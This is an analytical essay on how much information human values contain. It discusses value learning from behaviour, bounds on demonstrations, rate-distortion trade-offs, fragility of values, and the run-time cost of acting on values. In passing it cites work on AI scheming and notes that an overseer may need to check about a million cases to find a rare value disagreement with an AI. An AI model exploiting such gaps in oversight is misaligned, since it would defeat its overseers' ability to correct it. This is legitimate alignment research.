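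Unlike the others, this estimate counts practical knowledge of how to meet people's needs. The genome and the brain circuits determine that people feel pain, and labels record which answers they prefer, but none of these includes the correct dose of a painkiller. An AI needs such knowledge to treat people well, however good its intentions. The post counts only a starting package, good enough for the AI to go on learning without doing serious harm. It doesn't try to count everything a perfect account of human values would contain, as other estimates might, and its author suspects that total could be "truly vast". How good the starting package must be depends on how much error is acceptable.

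The author defends this approach with a thought experiment. Human explorers find a planet whose intelligent inhabitants have died out, leaving their libraries and an internet. The explorers could grow alien embryos in artificial wombs, and the author thinks they would probably know how to raise the children, after some mistakes. They could translate alien books on parenting, train a language model on alien text and ask it what a child would object to. Once the children could talk, they would complain, and the explorers could correct their methods.

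This is a good argument that a learner can collect many of the necessary bits later, by asking. But the analogies also assume learners who already care. The explorers want the children to be happy, and most parents and zookeepers want the same for those they look after. The post acknowledges that parents have instincts and that people are good at imagining how others feel. Twenty books may be enough for a person who already cares about animals without being enough to make anyone care about them.

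### Why behaviour and a preference for simplicity don't settle the matter

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong showed that a system that already predicts people well can't work out their values just by looking for the simplest set of values that explains what they do. It needs some additional information.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the system knows the person's policy, π, which is exactly what the person would do in every situation. To explain this policy, the system needs a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and bad judgement. A planner and reward function are compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

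A man says he is on a diet but eats cake every evening. Four different explanations predict this behaviour. He may want the cake and be good at getting it. He may want nothing and eat cake out of habit. He may want above all to avoid cake and be extremely bad at it. Most people would give the fourth explanation, that he wants both the cake and his health but gives too much weight to the present.

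The argument has five steps.

1. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. A system that acts on a guess therefore takes a large risk. Whatever it does, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose on any.

2. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help unless the true one is simple. Anyone who has a compatible pair can apply the planner to the reward function and get the policy, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

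3. Some absurd pairs are almost exactly that simple. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always produces π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both the reward and the planner, so that the person always does what he likes least. Each needs only π and a few more lines of code.

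4. Any pair can also be turned upside down. If p and R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that first reverses whatever reward it gets and then acts as p would. This adds only two minus signs, so the sensible account of what someone wants is hardly any simpler than its exact opposite.

5. The sensible account is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would reject it. It has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account also depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures, between people, and within one person according to the order of the questions.

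The first four steps are proved, given a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Without that condition the claims can fail, because someone who already knew the right pair could build it into the language. Mindermann and Armstrong call the fifth step a conjecture and support it with examples and the long history of failed attempts to find a simple rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that the missing information can't come from observation, but it doesn't show that there is a lot of it. Choosing between a reward function and its opposite takes one bit. A complete record of behaviour also includes what people say when asked whether they made a mistake, and a short program could extract these answers and treat them as correct. Armstrong and Mindermann object that the answers depend on the circumstances in which people are asked. That is true,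 but a rule such as "ask them the next morning, when they are calm" takes only a few words. The rule still has to be assumed, because the decision to trust the calm answer is a judgement about values. They call such rules normative assumptions and hope that a minimal set, with enough data, will be sufficient.

Language models have learned from millions of human comments on other people's mistakes, so they already represent much of what a normative assumption would refer to. But a model that predicts these comments could use that ability to help people or to exploit them, and something other than its predictions has to determine which.

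### Why demonstrations are not bits of values

With stronger assumptions, a system can learn from what people do. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had tasks like driving in mind, where an expert can show what to do but would struggle to write down the right balance between speed, safety and staying in lane. They assume that the reward in any state s is a weighted sum of k known features,

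R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The weights w are unknown, and their absolute values add up to at most 1.

The learner estimates the expert's average total for each feature, discounted by a factor γ at each step. It then looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every behaviour tried so far by the widest margin. It works out the best behaviour for those weights, adds it to those tried, and repeats until the margin is at most ε. The learner then does nearly as well as the expert on the true reward, even if it never finds the true weights.

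Abbeel and Ng prove that this works with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

A LessWrong essay on the dimensionality of values applies this formula to people. It concludes that learning complex values, with 1,000 dimensions, would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, and that learning a low-dimensional set would take about 200 times fewer. We get similar figures if ε is 0.01, γ is 0.9 and δ is 0.05. The formula then gives 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for 10, which is 177 times fewer.

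The theorem shows that m demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail, so it does not support the conclusion that learning complex values needs this many. The total also depends heavily on ε. With these settings the largest possible reward is 10, so an ε of 0.01 allows the learner to fall short by a thousandth of that reward. Allowing a shortfall of one hundredth reduces the total from 21 billion to 210 million.

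Even the factor of 200 comes mostly from the method of proof. Abbeel and Ng require the learner's feature totals to be close to the expert's in ordinary straight-line distance, which adds up the errors in all k features. But because the weights add up to at most 1, it is enough for each total to be within ε of the expert's, however many there are. Standard sampling theory says that this takes

m ≥ 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

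demonstrations, which is the same formula without the factor k. (The learner then has to search for the behaviour that matches best on the worst feature, instead of minimising the distance.)

| Features | Abbeel and Ng's bound | Bound with each feature within ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 1.7 billion | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 21 billion | 21 million |

Under the second bound, 1,000 dimensions require less than twice as many demonstrations as 10 dimensions. Low-dimensional values may still be easier to learn for other reasons, but this bound is not good evidence that they are.

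Neither column measures the information in values. If each of the 1,000 weights needs 10 bits, the whole set takes 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. 21 billion demonstrations would then be about two million per bit. The formula requires so many because it is meant to average out chance. A recording of a drive to work contains plenty of bits, but most of them describe the traffic, and the driver's tenth trip along an empty road shows nothing new. If the driver could answer questions about the weights reliably, 10,000 yes-or-no answers would be enough to specify them.

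This calculation also doesn't count the bits needed to describe the features, because the learner already has detectors for collisions and pedestrians. For human values the features would be things like friendship and humiliation, and describing them to a computer that starts with nothing would probably take far more than the 1.25 kilobytes for the weights. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features leave out part of the true reward, the learner's performance falls by at most an amount proportional to the largest error in any state. That error could be large if the missing feature is humiliation.

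### When the system already has the values

The more the decoder contains, the shorter the description can be. The upper estimate includes 10,000 books, which take up 100 GB. If the system already has a library of 100 million books, it takes 27 bits to point to one of them, so a list of all 10,000 takes 34 kilobytes and a list of the zookeeper's 20 takes 68 bytes. Either list is as useful as the books themselves to a reader that has the library.

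Values work the same way. Suppose a system held a perfect account of what each of the world's 8 billion people cares about. Specifying one person's values would then take only the 33 bits needed to pick out that person. If the system held just two candidates, such as a reward function and its opposite, one bit would be enough. If it held a single account under the label "human values", the label alone would specify them, as with the computer that prints human values at the press of a key. These small numbers wouldn't make anyone's values simple, because the system would already contain the information that describes them.

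A count such as 20 kilobytes for a constitution, or 77 words for an instruction, therefore measures the information a particular system lacks, so it depends on the system as much as on the values. The same 77 words would specify nothing to a computer with no concept of deception, and a much better model might need only a few of them.

A short pointer can also be ambiguous. "What people want" might mean what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would endorse after thinking it over, and these differ for the man with the cake. Distinguishing three meanings takes less than two bits, but someone has to notice that there are three. Even a system that predicts all three accurately can't tell from its predictions which one the speaker meant.

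## How does the count depend on the accuracy required?

The number of bits an approximate description needs depends on how much error is allowed. A 20-kilobyte constitution and a shelf of books on zookeeping, for example, describe only approximately how to treat people or animals well. An exact copy of a million coin tosses takes about a million bits. If one toss in ten may be wrong, 531,000 bits are enough, and if half may be wrong, almost none are needed because a file of zeros is accurate enough. A bit count for an approximate object is therefore meaningful only when the tolerated error is stated.

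### What accuracy costs

Shannon also founded rate-distortion theory, which describes this trade-off. The rate R is the number of bits, and the distortion D is the average error allowed. The theory assumes a source with known probabilities, so it best suits describing one person's values to somebody who knows how values vary across the population.

Suppose a person's values are a list of numbers, one for each independent dimension, such as how much the person cares about privacy. If each number follows a normal distribution with variance σ², and D is the average squared difference between the true number and the described one, each dimension takes

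R = ½ log2(σ²/D)

bits, as long as D is no more than σ². When D equals σ², the rate is zero, because guessing the population average is already that accurate.

| Independent dimensions | Error of 10% of the variance | Error of 1% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 bits | 33 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,661 bits (208 bytes) | 3,322 bits (415 bytes) |

A squared error of 1% of the variance means the description is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each tenfold cut in the squared error adds 1.66 bits per dimension, so describing a hundred times as many dimensions adds far more bits than making the description ten times as accurate. The totals are tiny because whoever reads the description is assumed to know already what every dimension means.

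Greater accuracy multiplies the number of bits by more when some dimensions matter much less than others. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 dimensions account for 95% of the total variance, and the other 990 share the remaining 5%. If the total error may be 10% of the variance, the best code leaves out the 990 small dimensions and takes 21 bits. If the error may be only 1%, the code must include all 1,000 dimensions and takes about 1,220 bits. So when a few directions in a reward model capture most of the variation in preferences, a rough description of those preferences may be short even though an accurate one could be long.

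These calculations measure error as squared distance, which is reasonable only if a small miss does little harm.

### Nine digits out of ten

In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, Yudkowsky argues that a goal system that is 90% right does not produce 90% of the value. He points out that dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly doesn't connect you to somebody who is 90% similar to him.

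Yudkowsky's examples come from an earlier essay, *Value is Fragile* (2009). A mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. He claims that several such omissions would each destroy nearly all the value of the future, but not that every error would.

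Elsewhere he makes a stronger claim, quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that if one starts to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result "falls off rapidly". Carlsmith also sketches the most general argument for fragility. A slightly wrong goal may agree well with the right one across the situations people normally meet, but a very powerful optimizer searches a much larger range of possibilities, where the agreement may break down. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong goal is then no better, judged by the right goal, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing. Carlsmith says this argument isn't airtight, since it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

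Changing a few bits can be disastrous. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a specification of values, which takes about one bit and makes an optimizer seek the worst possible outcome. But the paper adds that small changes usually have small effects, as when the loss rises smoothly with distance from the right answer.

The harm a wrong bit does also depends on the code. A ten-digit phone number and a ten-digit map reference both hold about 33 bits. A wrong last digit in the phone number reaches a stranger, but in the map reference it may put you only a few metres from the right spot. The shortest possible description of anything is especially fragile because it has no redundancy, and changing a bit tends to garble whatever follows. But thirteen extra bits are enough to correct any single flipped bit in a 1,000-byte specification. So if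 mutating a specification ruins the outcome, the encoding may be at fault. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for errors of meaning that no error-correcting code can detect, such as leaving out boredom.

### Are most errors minor?

The essay that puts human values at 10^8 to 10^12 bytes responds to the phone-number analogy by arguing that knowledge about treating people well has a structure, while the digits of a phone number have nothing to do with the personality of whoever answers. In parenting, medicine and zookeeping, a few mistakes are quickly fatal, more are harmful, and most are only annoying or matter only in unusual circumstances. Teachers cover the fatal ones first. The author guesses that a book by a bad parent might still be 90% right, and that the difference between good and perfect parents lies somewhere between 99% and 99.99%. Similarly, many parts of an aeroplane would kill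 everyone on board if they failed, but most parts of the seats, galley and toilets would not. The author concludes that a 99.9% accurate description of human values could lead to a future that was not great but was survivable and open to improvement.

An accuracy of 99.9% is enough only if few of the errors are in essential facts. Suppose the description contains 100,000 facts, of which 1,000 are essential. If 0.1% are wrong at random, on average one essential fact is wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 63%. The author's example is a doctor who knows 99.99% of a medical textbook but believes that strychnine cures colds. It is plausible that human students make few errors in the essentials, because they learn them first and hear them most often. This may be less plausible for a machine that learns from text, where people seldom state the most important things because everyone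 knows them. The author concedes that some fields have a high share of essentials, such as aerospace and any contest with an intelligent opponent.

### What would settle the dispute

The accuracy required depends heavily on whether errors in different parts of a value system interact. Suppose a good life needs ten things, one of which is friendship, and the value of a world is the geometric mean of their amounts (the tenth root of their product). With a fixed budget, the best plan spends 10% on each. An optimizer that slightly undervalues friendship, spending 9% on it and dividing the rest equally, loses only 0.06% of the possible value. One that leaves out friendship loses everything, because the product is then zero. If the value were the sum of the ten amounts instead, leaving out friendship would lose nothing, since the money would do as much good elsewhere.

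On the first assumption, the same values are robust to wrong weights but fragile to omissions. Carlsmith notes a related point by the researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. It would therefore help to know what kind of errors learning systems make. The reward models that ranked "love" or "freedom" highest, depending on which language model they came from, seem to weight these values differently rather than omit either one. But tests that use one-word answers could easily miss an omission.

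The accuracy required also depends on how hard anyone optimizes the result. Suppose an agent that cares nothing for friendship controls a tenth of the budget in the example, and people still divide the rest equally. Friendship's share drops to 9%, and the loss is again 0.06%. If the agent controls 99% of the budget, friendship gets 0.1% and the world loses 31% of its value. The world loses everything only if the agent controls the whole budget. Carlsmith observes that Yudkowsky generally assumes something will push the whole accessible universe hard toward what it favours. Someone who expects many agents with limited power can accept all of Yudkowsky's examples and still think much larger errors are tolerable.

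The count also depends on whether anyone can correct errors later. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that taking down a phone number is much more reliable if the other person can correct the digits. Similarly, MIRI accepts that if an AI works out what is right by studying and idealizing human decisions, two projects that both do this correctly could expect about equally good results, even if one has 20% kinder researchers. The reply to the phone-number analogy also assumes a cautious AI that goes on learning. On both accounts, the initial description only has to be accurate enough for the AI to keep moving towards the right values. Yudkowsky calls this "a satisficing threshold", a standard that a project either meets or misses, but he doesn't say how many bits it takes to meet it. The reply's figure of 10^8 to 10^12 bytes is an estimate of how much information the initial description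 needs.

### People as the standard of error

The differences between people's values are a natural standard for acceptable error. If a description is as close to your values as a decent stranger's values are, using it should be no worse than putting the stranger in charge.

In the Gaussian model this standard is easy to meet. The average squared distance between two people picked at random is 2σ² in each dimension, while the distance from a person to the population average is only σ². The average is therefore typically closer to your values than a stranger's values are, and describing it takes no bits about you in particular. By this standard, one description is enough for everyone. If the error may be only 1% of the variance, every person needs a separate description, which takes 415 bytes with 1,000 dimensions, or 3.3 terabytes for 8 billion people. So whether "human values" refers to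 one thing or to billions depends on the tolerance. The average may also describe hardly anyone, for example if half of a population is devout and half is atheist.

Carlsmith shows that this standard is awkward for the fragility argument, which sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be ruinous. Some of his friends would be content with repeating the best experience forever, or with a life of wonderful experiences inside a machine. By Yudkowsky's account, these values would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who only want to prevent suffering, have similar brains and often similar habits of thought. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim to fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

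Selfish goals show even more clearly that a small difference in description can lead to a very different outcome. If Bob wants everything for Bob and Sally wants everything for Sally, the descriptions of their goals could differ only in the 33 bits that pick out one person among 8 billion. Yet each would consider the other's ideal future nearly worthless.

Carlsmith says nobody has properly defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. He also thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than an AI that only made paperclips. If he is right, differences as large as those between people are usually tolerable, and an AI whose errors were of the same size and kind might be too.

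The kind of error also matters. People vary a lot in how much they value privacy or adventure, but hardly at all in whether pain is bad for them. If the accuracy required is set by how much people vary, a description of human values can be imprecise about privacy but must be precise about pain. An AI's values could be closer to the average person's than most people's are, summed over all dimensions, and the AI could still make an error about pain that no human makes.

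### How many bits does agreement take?

People and machines can also reduce their differences by exchanging information. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much they would need to exchange. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each a rule that scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. The agents can all apply the rules, but they have different private information and different initial beliefs about which state is actual. They exchange messages until any two agents' expected scores on every objective differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

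Nayebi's most general result is that there are objectives and beliefs for which every possible method of communication needs at least

Ω(M N² log(1/ε))

bits. The Ω means that the true number grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets. Ten times as many objectives need ten times as many bits, and ten times as many agents need a hundred times as many. Tightening ε from 10% to 1% only doubles the number. Objectives and accuracy enter this formula in much the same way as dimensions and accuracy enter rate-distortion theory, where the cost per dimension is also the logarithm of a ratio of sizes.

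The N² factor is less well supported. The first version of Nayebi (2025) derives it by adding up the bits for every pair of agents separately, but one message can serve many pairs. If 100 people each announce a number to within 1%, which takes about 7 bits, everyone can work out the average after about 700 bits. Counting 7 bits for each of the 4,950 pairs gives almost 35,000. Also, an AI that has to agree with 1,000 people doesn't need them to agree with one another, so only 1,000 of the 500,500 pairs matter.

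Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and recommends finding a small set of objectives on which people can agree. The formula supports the claim of intractability only if the number of objectives is enormous. For one person, one AI, 40,000 objectives and an ε of 1%, the expression in brackets comes to about a million bits, or 133 kilobytes. Nayebi's example of an unmanageable case has roughly one objective for each state of the world, and the number of states can be exponentially large.

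Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, after a number of messages that grows at most in proportion to

M N² S + M³ N⁷ / (ε²δ²),

where S is the largest number of states for any objective. Here accuracy is expensive, because tightening ε from 10% to 1% multiplies the second term by 100. For one objective and two agents, with ε and δ both at 10%, that term is 1.28 million, whereas the lower bound comes to about 13 bits. Constant factors would change both numbers, but the gap is too wide for the two formulas to settle what accuracy costs in practice.

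Nayebi proves a stronger lower bound, Ω(M N² (sν + log(1/ε))), for a narrower class of methods. In these methods, each bit can shift the listener's odds only by a limited factor, and the agents first construct shared initial beliefs by a particular procedure. In the bound, s is the smallest number of states for any objective, and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If s is a million and ν is 0.1, sν is 100,000, while log2(1/ε) for an accuracy of 1% is about 7, so nearly all the communication is used to settle what the world is like. Since the agents share the scoring rules from the beginning, the bound is about values only if the unknown state includes what people want.

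Nayebi shows that when agents estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, they may need at least about 1/ν samples to find a disagreement of size ν. If an AI and its overseer disagree only about one case in a million, they may have to examine about a million cases to notice. Nayebi therefore advises developers to concentrate their tests on the situations where errors would be most dangerous, instead of seeking the same accuracy everywhere. A system that is right in 99.9% of ordinary cases could still be wrong in all of those situations.

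## Does a small bit count mean a small cost at run time?

An agent needs computation and memory to act on its values. Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to the computation because it measures a program's length, not its running time. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out that a very short program that runs for a million years before giving an answer isn't very practical. A description of human values that fits into a few kilobytes could therefore be useless to an agent that has to decide something today, while a very large one can be quick to consult.

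### Measures that include time

Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, set out the two main ways of including running time. One is to fix a time limit, which gives the time-bounded complexity K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Tightening the limit can raise this number but never lower it, because it excludes slow programs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes K^t as the best compression possible when decompression has to finish within the limit.

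The other measure, which Leonid Levin introduced in 1984, adds time to length:

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log2 t),

where p is any program that outputs x in t steps and |p| is its length in bits. Lu and Oliveira's example is a program that has to produce a prime number with n binary digits without making random choices. In 2022 the fastest known method took about 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 1,000, the program need only contain the method and the number 1,000, so it is short. But its running time adds about 500 bits, half of what it would take to write out the prime.

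Levin used the logarithm because Kt measures how hard an object is to find from scratch. Someone who doesn't know the right program could try every short one, giving each a limited number of steps. One extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the running time doubles the work on each, so each adds one bit to Kt. The search takes roughly 2^Kt steps.

For the same reason, Kt barely increases with delays that would matter to an agent. A computer that performs a billion steps per second performs about 3×10^22 in a million years, which adds only 75 bits to Kt. A time limit is more useful here, because a developer can ask for the shortest description of human values that a particular machine can unpack in a day.

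Unlike K, K^t is computable in principle, because one can run every program up to the time limit and see which ones print x. In practice, computing it is probably infeasible. Lu and Oliveira cite a proof by Liu and Pass that estimating K^t for random strings is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them. If they exist, a time limit makes estimates of the size of human values more relevant but no easier to check.

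The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe* (1994), defines an object's logical depth as the plausible number of computational steps in its history. An object x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if, among randomly typed programs that print x, all but a fraction 2^-b take more than t steps. In a later post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he explains that an object's shortest program is its most plausible explanation, so that program's running time is the length of the object's most plausible history.

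A file of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A file of coin tosses has the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity but is also shallow, because copying it out is both the quickest way to print it and about the shortest. The digits of pi might be deep, since the only known short programs have to calculate them, but nobody has proved it. Bennett says even an old rock isn't deep if a computer can quickly simulate how it aged.

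Human values are probably deep, because evolution and culture took a long time to produce them and no known shortcut gives the same result. Under Bennett's "slow growth law", no quick process can make a deep object from a shallow one. A sterile bottle of nutrients would need something like geological time to produce its first bacterium, but a bottle with one bacterium in it soon fills with them. If human values are deep, a program could produce them quickly only by starting from something already deep, such as a genome, a library or a language model trained on human writing. Starting from a language model can therefore save an enormous amount of computation as well as bits.

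### Three costs in chess

An agent with a short description of its values may need to do three separate kinds of computation. It has to unpack the description into a usable form, score each outcome it considers, and predict which action leads to the outcome with the best score. Chess is a good illustration because its rules are exact and people have measured how much computation some of these steps take.

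The rules of chess fit in a very short program. *The world's smallest chess engines* (Silver, 2015) describes two programs that play by all the rules, including castling and en passant capture, one 1,251 bytes long and the other 1,433 characters. A 487-byte program plays without those two rules. The complete programs also contain code for choosing moves, so the rules and the definition of checkmate must take less than 1.3 kilobytes, for a computer that already understands the programming language.

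Scoring a finished chess game also takes little computation. A program can check in a tiny fraction of a second whether the king is under attack and whether any legal move would save it.

A chess endgame table lists every position with a small number of pieces and gives the result with perfect play. *Op1*, an article from the free chess server Lichess, explains that programs build these tables backwards from checkmate. A simple version first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the smaller tables first. The code probably takes no more than a few pages on top of the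 rules of chess.

revoof reports in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that there are 423,836,835,667,331 legal chess positions with seven pieces, and that the finished tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. Generating them took exactly five months on two machines, one with 384 threads and over a terabyte of memory. If the generating program is 10 kilobytes long, the tables are almost two billion times as large as the program. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so even a calculation of 10^20 steps would add only 67 bits.

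Looking up a position in the tables takes little computation once they exist. Lichess has a 63-tebibyte table (about 69 terabytes) for part of the eight-piece game, and finding the value of a position takes one or two lookups. The server keeps an index in 128 gibibytes of memory, about 0.2% of the table's size, and reads the relevant block from disk. In one seven-piece position, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. A program that searched forwards would have to look more than 500 moves ahead to find this win, but a program with the tables only has to look up the position after each legal move. Analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that only one move would draw in a position from the ninth game of Karpov and Kasparov's 1984 world championship match, and the Lichess table confirms it immediately.

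The remaining work is prediction, which still takes an enormous amount of computation at the start of the game. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* estimates by sampling how many positions a complete table would have to cover, which is about 10^30 times the number with seven pieces. With the compression and speed achieved for seven pieces, the complete table would fill 2×10^43 bytes and take 5×10^29 years to build. Lichess says that even a complete eight-piece set, with 3.8×10^16 positions, is "not on the horizon". Chess programs therefore search only some of the possible continuations and estimate the rest. Their description of what counts as winning is perfect and very short, but it doesn't include the best first move.

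### What the three costs look like for values

The genome is the best-known example of a compact description of human values that would take an enormous amount of computation to unpack. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* discusses extracting the values by simulating every atom of a human body, and then whole groups or societies. A human body has about 7×10^27 atoms. If simulating each atom took only one operation per femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), an optimistic assumption, 20 years of one life would take about 4×10^51 operations. A supercomputer performing 10^18 operations per second would need about 10^26 years, or 10^16 times the age of the universe. Simulating a society of 10,000 people over 1,000 years would take 500,000 times as long. In Levin's measure, the computation for that society adds about 24 bytes to the genome.

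According to the post, a very intelligent system could probably find approximations that reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, but it is unclear whether the result would be practical. A much coarser simulation might update 10^14 synapses a thousand times a second. Simulating 20 years of one person's life this way would take 6×10^25 operations, or two years on the same supercomputer. But the programmer would have to know how a genome builds a brain and how its synapses learn, and including those rules would make the program longer. Working the rules out from the behaviour of atoms instead would require as much computation as the original simulation. So a longer description can save time, and the shortest useful description may be much longer than the shortest possible one.

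The post similarly concludes that the representation should be one that a human-level or mildly superhuman system could unpack. The length of such a representation is essentially K^t with a realistic time limit, which is why the post's estimate starts at 100 MB of books. The genome's size bounds K, but not K^t for any time limit that matters to a developer.

The same problem arises for intelligence. Smith, who estimated the information content of human intelligence from proteins, also constructed what he calls a universally asymptotically competitive intelligence, a remarkably short program that meets a mathematical definition of intelligence. He credits Marcus Hutter with similar ideas a few years earlier. The program is useless in practice because it would take an enormous time to do anything interesting. Methods like this typically consider every possible program in turn, and there are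 about 10^301 programs that are 1,000 bits long. If human values also have a short description, then so does a complete agent that combines them with such a program, but the agent would be too slow to use.

Scoring outcomes seems much easier once the values are in a usable form. People often react to an injury or an insult within a second, and the neurons that make an animal hungry respond to a few hormones in the blood. Reward models give a rough figure for machines. A reward model with 8 billion parameters uses each parameter about once for every token it reads. If an agent with a trillion parameters uses all of them for every token it writes, writing the answer takes 125 times as much computation as scoring it, so scoring adds 0.8% to the computation. The share would be larger for agents that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many large models do.

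Some judgements take longer. Someone might need weeks to decide whether to move a parent into a nursing home, but much of that time goes on prediction, such as working out whether she would make friends there or how fast her illness will progress. Similarly, a government that wants less poverty can state the goal in a sentence and recognise success, but economists disagree about which policies would achieve it. A better description of human values would do little to improve these predictions.

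People act on human values with a single brain, which also has to see, walk and talk, so none of the three costs has to be prohibitive. An artificial agent might be less efficient, but acting on human values about as well as people do can't inherently require a planet-sized computer.

### Storing evaluations as habits

An agent doesn't have to score its options each time it acts. With the sizes above, if developers have a chatbot write 16 answers and let a reward model choose the best, each reply takes about 16 times as much computation as a single answer, nearly all of it for writing the answers. If they use the reward model only in training, it doesn't run during conversations. The chatbot writes one answer, which will often be about as good as the one the reward model would have picked.

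Evolution does something similar. Over many generations, natural selection did the equivalent of calculating how foods affect an animal's number of descendants, and as a result sweet food tastes good. An animal can then judge a meal by its taste with almost no effort. This can go wrong, because people still like sugar when there is so much of it that it damages their health.

Stored evaluations may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that stalemate was a win for the player with no legal moves instead of a draw. A short description of the goal applies to every position, so a program that searches ahead and checks the result against it would need one changed line to play for the new goal. A program that picks moves by learned habit would keep avoiding positions it should now seek until it was retrained, because its habits were only correct for the games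 it trained on.

Storing evaluations through training adds a further risk, because a neural network gives an answer to any input, including one unlike anything in its training. A chess table, by contrast, has no entry for a position with too many pieces, so a program can detect when it needs another method. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on close copies of a test did not improve a model's behaviour on separate audits, which suggests that the risk applies to values.

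An agent could rely on habits for ordinary decisions and consult an explicit account of its values in unusual ones, roughly as a careful doctor does. This keeps the average amount of computation low if unusual cases are rare. But the agent has to recognise that a case is unusual, and if it fails to, it won't consult the explicit account.

### How much memory values would take

Suppose an agent's neural network takes up 1 terabyte. At one byte per parameter, that is a trillion parameters, roughly the size Carlsmith assumes for GPT-4 in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*. The table compares the network's size with four of the estimates.

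| Size of values | Where the figure comes from | Share of a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kilobytes | compressed pseudocode for the hypothalamus | 0.000003% |
| 25 MB | Yudkowsky's withdrawn limit on what selection can maintain | 0.0025% |
| 8 GB | a whole model that has learned about goodness, among much else | 0.8% |
| 10^12 bytes | an illustrated library on how to treat people well | 100% |

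The share is negligible for the first two figures and small for the third. Only the library would matter, because keeping it in memory alongside the network would double the memory an agent needs. The agent could avoid this by keeping the library on disk and reading only the pages it needs, as the chess server does with its tables.

The larger figures also exaggerate what a goal adds to an agent. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. If at most 1% of a trillion parameters represent concepts of that complexity, and the model knows at least 10,000 of them, each takes at most a million parameters on average. By this estimate, a value system made up of a thousand such concepts would take a billion parameters, or 0.1% of the model. At one byte each, that is 1 GB. The 1% is an assumption, though Carlsmith considers the result conservative.

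An agent that deals with people needs such concepts anyway, so Carlsmith thinks the relevant quantity is the extra resources needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If a model had 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), it could label each one with 50 bits. A thousand labels would take 50,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes. He warns against relying heavily on this picture, because nobody knows whether networks store goals as pointers to concepts. But a model may well be able to reuse most of the parameters that represent a concept when acting on that concept, in which case the extra parameters would take up a tiny share of its memory.

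A description of human values takes up a smaller share of a model as the model grows. An 8 GB description would fill an 8 GB model but only 0.8% of a 1 TB model. The share would stay constant only if agents' values became more detailed as fast as their knowledge did.

### Does the share of computation shrink too?

It isn't obvious that the share of computation also falls. Suppose an agent considers n options, and that each takes p operations to predict and s to score. The share of its computation that goes on scoring is

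ns / (np + ns) = s / (p + s),

which doesn't depend on n. If p is 1,000 and s is 10, scoring takes 1% of the computation whether the agent weighs ten options or ten million. A chess program works the same way. On a computer a thousand times as fast it can examine a thousand times as many positions, but it has to score them all. So greater capability that comes from weighing more options leaves the share level.

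Scoring's share of the computation falls if the agent instead uses its extra capability to predict more carefully. If it uses 100 times as much computation to predict each option, the share drops from 1% to 0.01%. The share also falls if the agent uses a quick rule to reject most options and applies its full values only to the few that remain.

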